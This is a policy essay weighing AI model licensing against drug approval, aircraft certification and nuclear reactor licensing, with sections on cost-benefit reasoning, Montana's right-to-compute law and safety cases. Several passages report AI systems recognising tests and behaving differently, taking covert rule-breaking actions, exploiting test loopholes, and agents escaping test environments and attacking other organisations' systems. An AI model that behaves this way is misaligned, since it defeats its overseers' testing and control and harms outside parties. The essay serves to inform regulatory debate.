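| 3 months, catches a tenth | 30% | 3% |
| 12 months, catches a tenth | The review never pays | 12% |

The 0.6% chance applies to each model, so if developers released ten such models a year, the chance of at least one trillion-dollar catastrophe would be nearly 6% a year. A critic can fairly ask for evidence for such a frightening claim, and a supporter can answer that nobody will have accident statistics until it is too late to use them.

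The other inputs are no easier to settle. d should count only disasters that the company's own tests would have missed, and it falls if a foreign developer soon releases a similar model. Estimating H requires putting a dollar value on lives. US agencies often value preventing one death at about $13 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to about 77,000 deaths, but there is no agreed figure for extinction.

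Supporters of licensing would say that B is smaller than a company's advertising suggests, since people can keep using the previous model while they wait. Critics would say it is larger, because a model can speed up medical research and work on its own successor. Critics would also expect T to grow once officials learned that they get more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

The formula includes the loss from models that arrive late, but not from models that nobody builds because getting a permit is too much trouble. It also omits the risk, raised by Howard, that officials or companies will abuse their control. Someone who thinks that risk is large could accept every number in the table and still oppose the licence.

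### The right to compute

Some opponents of licensing have tried to put the presumption of freedom into law. Montana's governor signed Senate Bill 212 on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) calls it the first state "right to compute" act. In the preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), lawmakers complained that federal and state governments were proposing far-reaching restrictions on the private use of computers.

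The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test is close to strict scrutiny. Montana extends it from speech to the ownership and use of computers, so the Act could protect even a training run.

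The Act could not stop a federal licence, because valid federal law overrides state law. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later Montana legislature could pass a licensing law that made an exception to it. The Act would matter most if a state agency or a city tried to restrict AI developers under an older, general power.

Even then, a judge would have to decide what some awkward wording means. The Act protects computing for "lawful purposes", and the state could argue that training without a required permit isn't lawful. A developer would answer that "lawful" describes the purpose of the work, and that otherwise the state could escape the Act by banning whatever it liked. The sentence also refers to restrictions that infringe fundamental rights to property and free expression, and a court could read this as covering only restrictions that would infringe those rights even without the Act.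 On the broader reading, a permit for every large training run would be hard to defend. A rule limited to models that had shown a specific, deadly ability would have a better chance, since preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a licence to release a model, because the sentence mentions owning and using computers but not publishing what they produce.

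The bill's second half requires shutdowns of critical infrastructure that AI controls. Montana's lawmakers thus gave computing in general a presumption of freedom and put a safety duty on one dangerous use, much as Howard had recommended.

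## Does drug approval offer a workable pattern for AI models?

Nobody yet has the numbers needed to judge whether reviewing an AI model is worth the delay. Economists have been estimating those numbers for medicines for fifty years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides which medicines companies may sell, has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938. In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an AI regulator similar to the FDA.

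### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, and most compounds go no further. Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014) reports 5,000 to 10,000 failures for each drug that the FDA approves. To test a compound on people, the company must send the FDA its animal results and a plan for the trials. Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process* explains that the company may not recruit anyone until 30 days have passed or it has met the agency's requests. If the FDA raises no objection within the 30 days, the trial can begin.

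In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they test it on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In Phase 3, they test it on 300 to 3,000 patients, often against a placebo or an existing treatment. According to FDA's *Step 3*, this phase supplies most of the safety data, because longer and larger trials can reveal rare or delayed harm. The agency estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third. About six in every hundred drugs that enter human trials therefore pass all three phases, which can take a decade.

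The company then applies to sell the drug, with its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label. FDA specialists normally have six to ten months to decide. *Certified Safe* cites a median review time of 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022. Much of the drop followed a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, who work to deadlines.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, called an indication, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* notes that the company must show the drug works for the indication it is marketed for. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other uses, though the company generally may not advertise them. The FDA therefore leaves much of the control over medicines to the medical profession.

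Once a drug is on sale, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Follow-up is a weak part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. Releasing an AI model on condition that its developer finishes the safety work later would probably run into the same problem.

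### What thalidomide changed

Congress built this system in response to deaths. A 1906 law let the government act only against medicines already on the market. In 1937 an American company sold a common antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, having checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. It killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law then made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

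Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women abroad took for morning sickness, has caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its evidence was inadequate, which restarted the 60-day review period. About 20,000 Americans still took it, in what the encyclopedia calls an unregulated clinical trial.

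Both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. The FDA lists the main changes:

- Companies had to prove that a drug worked, through well-controlled clinical studies by qualified experts.
- People in those studies had to give informed consent.
- The agency had 180 days to decide, and a company could not sell the drug without its approval.
- Companies had to report serious side effects after the drug went on sale.

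A drug could no longer go on the market just because the agency had not objected, as the FDA explains in its history of the law. This change replaced a waiting period, during which the agency could veto a drug, with a full licensing requirement.

Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, so the requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped it, and the older safety review had already kept it off sale. Under most AI proposals, a developer would have to show that a model is safe, not that it is useful. Large trials of effectiveness account for much of the expense of a new drug, so the costs that economists found after 1962 may overstate what a safety licence for AI would cost.

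### Peltzman and the drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure those costs, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced about 41 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using data from before the amendments, he estimated how the number of new drugs varied with the size of the market. That relationship predicted that the old rate would continue, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also found few signs that patients had wasted a lot of money on useless new drugs before 1962. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

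In the same year, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States, and drugs that reached both countries usually reached Britain first. Critics of the FDA called this the "drug lag".

Peltzman studied only one country and one change in the law, so something else could have slowed research at the same time. Thalidomide itself had frightened companies and doctors, and chemists may have used up the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had introduced a milder, voluntary review. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in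 Britain. The amendments therefore probably reduced innovation, but by less than Peltzman thought.

Peltzman's doubts about the benefits look weaker too. After 1962, the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help review the drugs it had approved under the old law. By 1984, the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman measured spending, while the review counted products, so they could both be right if the ineffective drugs sold badly. But doctors would then have had to recognize on their own that nearly a third of the products didn't work, which is a lot to expect.

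The best evidence on delay comes from the 1992 law on fees. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. They put the years lost to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons at 56,000 at the very most. This is a strong argument for giving a regulator enough staff, but it doesn't show that patients would gain from abolishing the review, because companies still had to produce the same evidence.

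### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a harmful product or hold back a good one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and newspapers photographed the children thalidomide had injured, but people who die because a good drug arrived late usually don't know it could have saved them. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find one congressional investigation of the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking its approvals were too frequent to count. This gives officials who want to keep their jobs a reason to delay or refuse approval.

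Patients can also organise to press a regulator for faster approval. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created faster approval routes for drugs that treat deadly diseases. An AI regulator might face such pressure constantly, because the applicant would be one of the richest companies in the country and could tell every user about the model they were missing. I would not assume that an AI agency would be as timid as the FDA of the 1960s.

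Review deadlines can reduce delays in drug approval, but they may also lead regulators to approve more unsafe drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their data.

The right level of caution also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the risk of approving a useless drug against the risk of rejecting an effective one, given the harm each disease does. Regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial by luck. The calculation favoured accepting 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. Nobody can yet repeat this calculation for AI, because it requires knowing how often a test is wrong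 and how much harm follows, and so far neither figure is available.

### Where Carpenter and Ezell find a poor fit

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system that links required tests to the power to refuse approval. Because they might be refused, firms test more than they otherwise would and use the methods that officials prefer. Drug companies also earn most of their money from their newest products, so they have good reason not to mislead an agency whose approval they will soon need again.

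For drug-style approval to work, officials must know what the product is and who is making it, be able to confirm that it has been tested, and know what injuries to look for. Drug regulators have had decades to learn that many medicines damage the liver, how to detect the damage early, and how often it leads to a transplant or death.

AI fits several of these conditions badly. A drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so officials can combine results from thousands of patients. Developers and customers keep changing an AI model, so it is unclear whether a finding about one version applies to the next. A failed drug can sit on a shelf and do little harm, but a thief could run a model that its developer had decided never to release.

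A deeper problem is that nobody can list everything a frontier model might do wrong, let alone give each failure a probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare model testers to the officials who ran stress tests on financial firms before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a bad enough fall in house prices, because people tend to test for disasters they have already imagined. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule whenever someone can describe an apocalyptic scenario.

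Harm from a model may also spread beyond its users. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but a model that helped someone release a virus could injure people even in countries that had refused to license the model. It is a little encouraging that drug standards have converged across countries, with European regulators starting out looser than the FDA and moving towards the American standards.

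Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe the greatest obstacles, but they don't call approval regulation impossible. Drug law took most of a century to develop, and it started in 1906 without any power to block ordinary medicines. They suggest that governments could learn from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements and incident registers, while researchers standardise their tests. Drug regulators now often accept a substitute measure, such as tumour shrinkage, when measuring survival would take too long. An AI regulator would similarly need test scores that reliably predict real-world danger, and incident reports are one way to find out which scores do. Congress passed both major drug laws only after harm had occurred, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach is risky if the harm is irreversible.

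### A complete scheme on paper

*Certified Safe* describes a full approval system for AI. The system borrows more from aircraft certification than from medicine, but like the FDA, it would control testing as well as sale. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would take each large model through five stages.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computation it intends to use | Whether the model exceeds 10^26 operations and enters the process |
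| Before training | Design, data, timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and a secure data centre | Whether training may start |
| Training | Test results at intervals, compared with the predictions | Whether to pause the run, and what the finished model must satisfy |
| Before release | Experiments, and an argument that the model meets each requirement | Whether to allow release, and on what conditions |
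| After release | Incident reports, repeat tests and notice of changes | Whether to suspend or revoke the approval |

The predictions are the most original part. The regulator could stop a training run if, a third of the way through, the model already matched the best in the world and was likely to improve a lot more. Before release, officials would have full access to the model and repeat some of the developer's experiments, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. To save time, officials and the developer would agree on the tests during training.

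The proposal grades twelve obstacles to its scheme, three as shallow, four as blurry and five as deep, meaning that the scheme needs significant further work before it can succeed. One deep obstacle is secret use of an unapproved model inside the company. Another is the falling cost of training. The proposal cites a forecast that a model with the abilities implied by the threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A third deep obstacle is the effect of delay on America's lead.

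The other two problems are harder to work around because they concern the content of the licence. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or how to show that a model meets them. *Certified Safe* still calls approval regulation promising. But until someone solves both problems, the agency would be able to refuse a licence without having a sound basis for deciding when to do so.

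### One model at the agency

Suppose a developer applies to release a general-purpose model to the public through a chat window and a programming interface. The FDA would first ask what the model is for. The developer could honestly answer "writing, coding and answering questions", but this would be useless as an indication because it excludes almost nothing. *Certified Safe* would instead define the approval by setting, such as internal use by trusted staff or release to everyone. This is more practical, but it loses the protection that doctors provide. No professional judges whether a particular use of a public chatbot is wise, so the model is closer to a medicine sold without a prescription.

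A trial population is harder to choose for an AI model than for a drug. A drug trial recruits people with the disease, who accept some risk in the hope of getting better. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may never use it, so they wouldn't appear in the trial and couldn't give informed consent. Testers could release the model to a small group first to see how ordinary customers behave, but they would learn little about the rare expert with bad intentions, whom officials most want to know about.

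Suppose the developer adds a web browser to an approved model, and a customer then trains the model further on chemistry papers. The browser lets the model act on the world, though its weights are unchanged. The training does change the weights, but the company that holds the approval didn't do it. *Certified Safe* would require the developer to repeat a large sample of tests if it fine-tuned a model during the review. After release, the developer would give notice of safety fixes and repeat some tests while the model stayed in use. Changes by customers are harder to handle, because customers may lack the developer's expertise and its access to information about the model.

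The FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI offer a partial answer. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An AI agency could approve routine updates this way and require a fresh review when a model gained a new kind of access or its test scores rose sharply. But the agency couldn't plan for the changes strangers make to an open-weight model. It would have to test the most dangerous version a capable person could make and use the results to decide whether to approve the original.

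### Can the tests support a pass?

Drug regulators can use statistics to quantify their uncertainty. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, regulators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If a developer tries a million prompts and gets no dangerous answers, the same rule implies that the failure rate is probably below three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 dangerous answers in a billion conversations. Even that limit holds only if the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones, and attackers look for prompts that the testers missed.

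Products can also behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a patient's liver doesn't respond differently to a drug because the patient is in a safety trial. Volkswagen put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests, and *Certified Safe* uses the case to warn about deliberate cheating by companies. An AI model could learn to do the same without anyone at the company intending it, if training rewarded it for behaving well in situations that looked like tests.

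Evidence for this worry grew in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second study that year found that recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became less common if the model believed it was in a test and more common if it didn't. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising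 the tests.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by an international panel of experts, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Officials can reduce the problem with secret tests, access to the model's internal workings and close monitoring after release, but none of these yet gives an error rate comparable to a drug trial's.

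Tests of AI models are much better at proving danger than safety. If a model writes a working attack on a hospital's computers, officials know that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, or someone may find a better method next month. Existing models became more capable, with no change to their weights, when people began prompting them to reason step by step. The FDA can make a company prove that a drug is safe and effective because trials can usually settle the question. An AI agency that demanded equally good proof of safety today would have to refuse every frontier model or approve models on evidence it knew was inadequate. It could more easily justify refusing a model because a test revealed a danger than certifying one because the tests found none.

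## Do aircraft certification and nuclear licensing fit AI models?

Drug regulators learn about a medicine mainly by watching what it does to patients. Aircraft and reactor regulators can't wait for data from crashes and meltdowns, so they rely more on engineers' accounts of how the machine could fail. That approach seems closer to what an AI regulator would need. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 model launches before he resigned, argued in an essay for the Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

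### Three certificates for an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three kinds of certificate before a new airliner carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate approves the factory once the maker shows it can build copies that match the design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it, which was a failure of production rather than design. AI developers would hardly need the second and third certificates, since every copy of a model's weights is identical until somebody changes it.

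*Certified Safe* bases its approach on the type certificate because aircraft and AI projects follow a similar course. In both, engineers design a product, spend heavily to build a testable version, and monitor it after it enters service. For an aircraft, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on ground tests of the structure and flight tests of the prototype.

Aircraft engineers also list the ways each system could fail and rate the consequences. Under FAA guidance, a "catastrophic" failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's work but leaves them able to cope, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

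Regulators reached the one-in-a-billion figure by rough arithmetic. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an airliner might have 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

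Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and neither failure makes the other more likely, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one fire can destroy both. The method works in aviation because airlines have flown thousands of identical parts for decades, and because independent investigators look for the cause of every crash and publish what they find.

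Aviation regulators make an exception for software and approve it without knowing how often it fails, which is a useful precedent for AI. Code doesn't wear out, so engineers have no failure rate to use. Regulators instead accept evidence of how programmers made it. For the most critical code, the usual standard, DO-178C, expects programmers to trace each requirement to the lines that carry it out and to test every decision in the program. But no engineer can trace a safety requirement to particular parameters among the billions in a frontier model.

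The aviation system as a whole has an impressive safety record. *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That record ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The collision had to do with routes and air traffic control, not a failure of certification. Much of what keeps passengers safe is separate from design approval.

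### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and Congress lets it delegate the work. Boeing's own employees made many of the findings that a design met federal rules. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in the 1960s. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

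Boeing did not rate an MCAS fault in normal flight as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within about four seconds. The milder rating allowed the design to depend on a single sensor. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. During flight testing, Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In an internal Boeing survey cited by the committee, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

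Several recent proposals would have AI companies hire outside auditors to check their safety work. An outside firm is more independent than a Boeing employee, but a firm that hopes for next year's contract has some of the same reasons to be lenient. The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. A legislature could copy the arrangement for AI at little cost.

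Paying reviewers independently of Boeing would not have solved the whole problem, because the FAA approved a weaker version of MCAS than the one Boeing sold. An AI auditor has the same problem whenever a developer retrains a model after the audit, and will seldom know enough about the model to notice the change. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and by restricting the FAA from delegating certification of critical features until it had reviewed the assumptions behind them. Both requirements would be fairly easy to apply to AI.

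### Permission to build a reactor, then to run it

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence. A company can apply first for a construction permit and later for an operating licence or, since 1989, for both together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety.

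The main document is a safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant's design and its site, including earthquake and flood risks. The company also calculates whether the emergency systems would keep the fuel covered and the building sealed in a set of accidents, such as the break of a large cooling pipe. The construction permit requires only a preliminary version of the report, while the operating licence requires the final one.

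These two steps resemble a licence to train and a licence to release, but an AI model can be dangerous before its release, whereas a half-built reactor without fuel can't melt down. A partly trained model can already be worth stealing. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* recounts how AI agents broke out of their test environments into other organisations' systems in 2026.

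Reactor engineers also estimate failure rates, with far less data than aircraft engineers have. The NRC's working target is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, and five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 years of operation. The NRC regulated only the Three Mile Island reactor, so the figures don't prove that the agency missed its target, but they suggest caution about calculated rates. Robinson thinks a serious loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a meltdown. A regulator who agreed would want AI models to have an even lower failure rate than reactors, but nobody can yet calculate a model's failure rate.

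Nuclear regulators can also control the industry through its fuel. A reactor needs uranium or plutonium, which the owner must also have a licence to possess. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal the container and compare the amount with the records, so a theft leaves a shortage. This check doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original file in place. Advanced chips are easier to count than weights, but regulators can't tell from a register of chips whether a copied model is running on someone else's hardware.

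### Did licensing make reactors expensive?

American reactors became far more expensive from the late 1960s on, and critics of licensing often blame the regulator. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. American plants begun in the mid-1960s cost around $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Those still under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt. New safety rules arrived during construction, and builders had to tear out and redo finished work while interest accumulated.

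The same paper found that costs fell over time in South Korea, which also licenses reactors, so a permit requirement can't explain the American increase by itself. Korean companies built the same designs repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different ones. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the construction costs of American plants by component. "Soft" costs such as supervising labour made up over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and safety regulation accounted for only part of that. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

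The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia show how hard it is to separate the causes of delay and rising cost. The company applied for a licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the second reactor did not enter service until 2024. The project's cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Construction began before the detailed design was finished, and the main contractor went bankrupt. But the builders also had to seek well over a hundred licence amendments as the work departed from the approved plan. The amendments may be the more relevant warning for AI, since developers change their models constantly.

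The US government has been trying to speed up the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the agency to license reactors without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. It also cut fees for applicants with advanced designs. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. NRC staff completed the safety review for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the staff had put off open safety questions until the operating licence. Even the faster schedule would be too slow for AI, where a developer may replace its best model two or three times in 18 months.

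### Safety cases

Some industries require a company to write an argument for safety and invite others to challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company states its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The method spread in Britain after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. A British offshore operator may not start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case, so the case serves as the application for a permit.

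*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. In the simplest version, the developer argues that the model is incapable of causing a particular harm. To argue that a model won't help an amateur break into a power company's network, for example, the developer describes the likely attacks, chooses test tasks that an attacker would have to manage, shows that the model fails them, and argues that its testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to draft a template for this argument in 2024, and in 2025 it published sketches of safety cases for models that could do harm but are closely monitored.

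The simplest safety argument, that a model is incapable of a serious attack, is becoming harder to make. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The developer of such a model can't rely on that argument. It has to show that the model won't attempt an attack or that the safeguards would stop it, and both are much harder to support with evidence.

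Companies had begun to adopt parts of the method by then. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a promise to make an "affirmative case" that a developer had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Misaligned models pursue goals their makers did not intend. In 2025 Anthropic published a trial report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but not with all of its reasoning.

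OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and it had twice paused training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, which can teach the model to cheat. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

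Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, isolate the model from outside systems, and monitor it during training. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of this awareness at which the run is blocked. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

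OpenAI's internal procedure requires a safety case for a training run, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague who did not help draft the case must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time.

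The dissenting report addresses a known weakness of safety cases. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved. Such failures are less likely when someone has the job of finding flaws in the safety case, provided that person's career doesn't depend on the run going ahead.

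But OpenAI's reviewers are its own executives, so the procedure resembles Boeing's more than the British oil regulator's. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the real version of these practices would be "miles ahead of where we are today" but doubted it would be enough. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, that it now required a safety review before development moved to the next stage, and that these requirements slowed its releases.

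At the end of that month, OpenAI made a broader request in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared standards under which no developer would pass certain levels of capability without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The company complained that it had paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It suggested setting the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might track ability better than a compute threshold does, but it does not measure how often a model does harm.

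### Five tests

The comparison with AI comes out differently depending on which feature of an industry one looks at.

| Test | Airliner | Power reactor | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded purpose | Flies within approved limits of weight, speed and height | Makes heat and electricity at one site | Attempts almost any task that a user can describe |
| Measurable failure rate | Good for parts; unavailable for software | Calculated, with few accidents to check it against | None that a regulator could rely on |
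| Traceable inputs | Makers and airlines keep records of parts | Inspectors can weigh and seal the fuel | Advanced chips are traceable; copied weights are not |
| Few operators | Few makers; pilots need licences | Fewer than 100 American reactors; control-room staff need licences | Few developers, but anyone can be a user |
| Carries expression | No | No | Its outputs probably do |

Frontier AI fits the licensing model best in having few developers, as long as model weights stay private. But licensing those developers does little to make the models safe in use. Aviation and nuclear regulators also license operators, including pilots trained on the particular type of aircraft they fly, whereas a chatbot's user may be a child.

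A regulator could license a model for one job, such as reading aircraft maintenance records. Testers could then run it on a representative sample of those records and count its errors. This is a sensible way to regulate AI inside an airliner or a power station, but the licence gives no assurance about how the same model behaves in a public chatbot.

An aviation precedent complicates AI companies' free-expression argument. In the 1980s, federal appeals courts allowed product-liability claims over faulty charts that pilots used to land, although a chart is printed information. The Ninth Circuit later explained that such charts were technical tools, more like a compass than a book. A model that steers a machine might count as such a tool, but one that answers questions about history would not, and a frontier model does both. Nuclear law restricts information as well as reactors, as in the case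 against *The Progressive*.

### Did licensing wait for understanding?

Supporters of AI licensing can accept most of these differences and reply that governments licensed other dangerous technologies before anyone understood them well. Waiting for reliable failure rates would have delayed licensing by decades.

The history mostly supports this. Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, while engineers were still arguing about why boilers exploded. It did not require proper pressure tests and licences for engineers until 1852. Federal aircraft certificates date from 1927, long before the one-in-a-billion rule. British officials certified the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, and investigators understood how cabin pressure had weakened the metal only after they repeatedly pumped a fuselage full of water until it cracked.

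Nuclear power is an even clearer example. In 1956 the government's advisory committee reported that it lacked the information to say that Fermi 1, a proposed reactor near Detroit, would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a construction permit anyway and planned to settle the open questions before the reactor operated. The Supreme Court upheld that approach in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The first thorough American estimate of how often reactor cores might melt did not appear until 1975.

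By the time governments regulated boilers and aircraft, though, people had already died, and inspectors knew roughly what counted as failure, such as a boiler bursting under test, even if the theory was poor. Reactors were licensed before any commercial accident, but only because the government had owned the technology since the war. The 1954 Act let private companies into a field that had been closed to them, whereas an AI licence would restrict what companies are already free to do.

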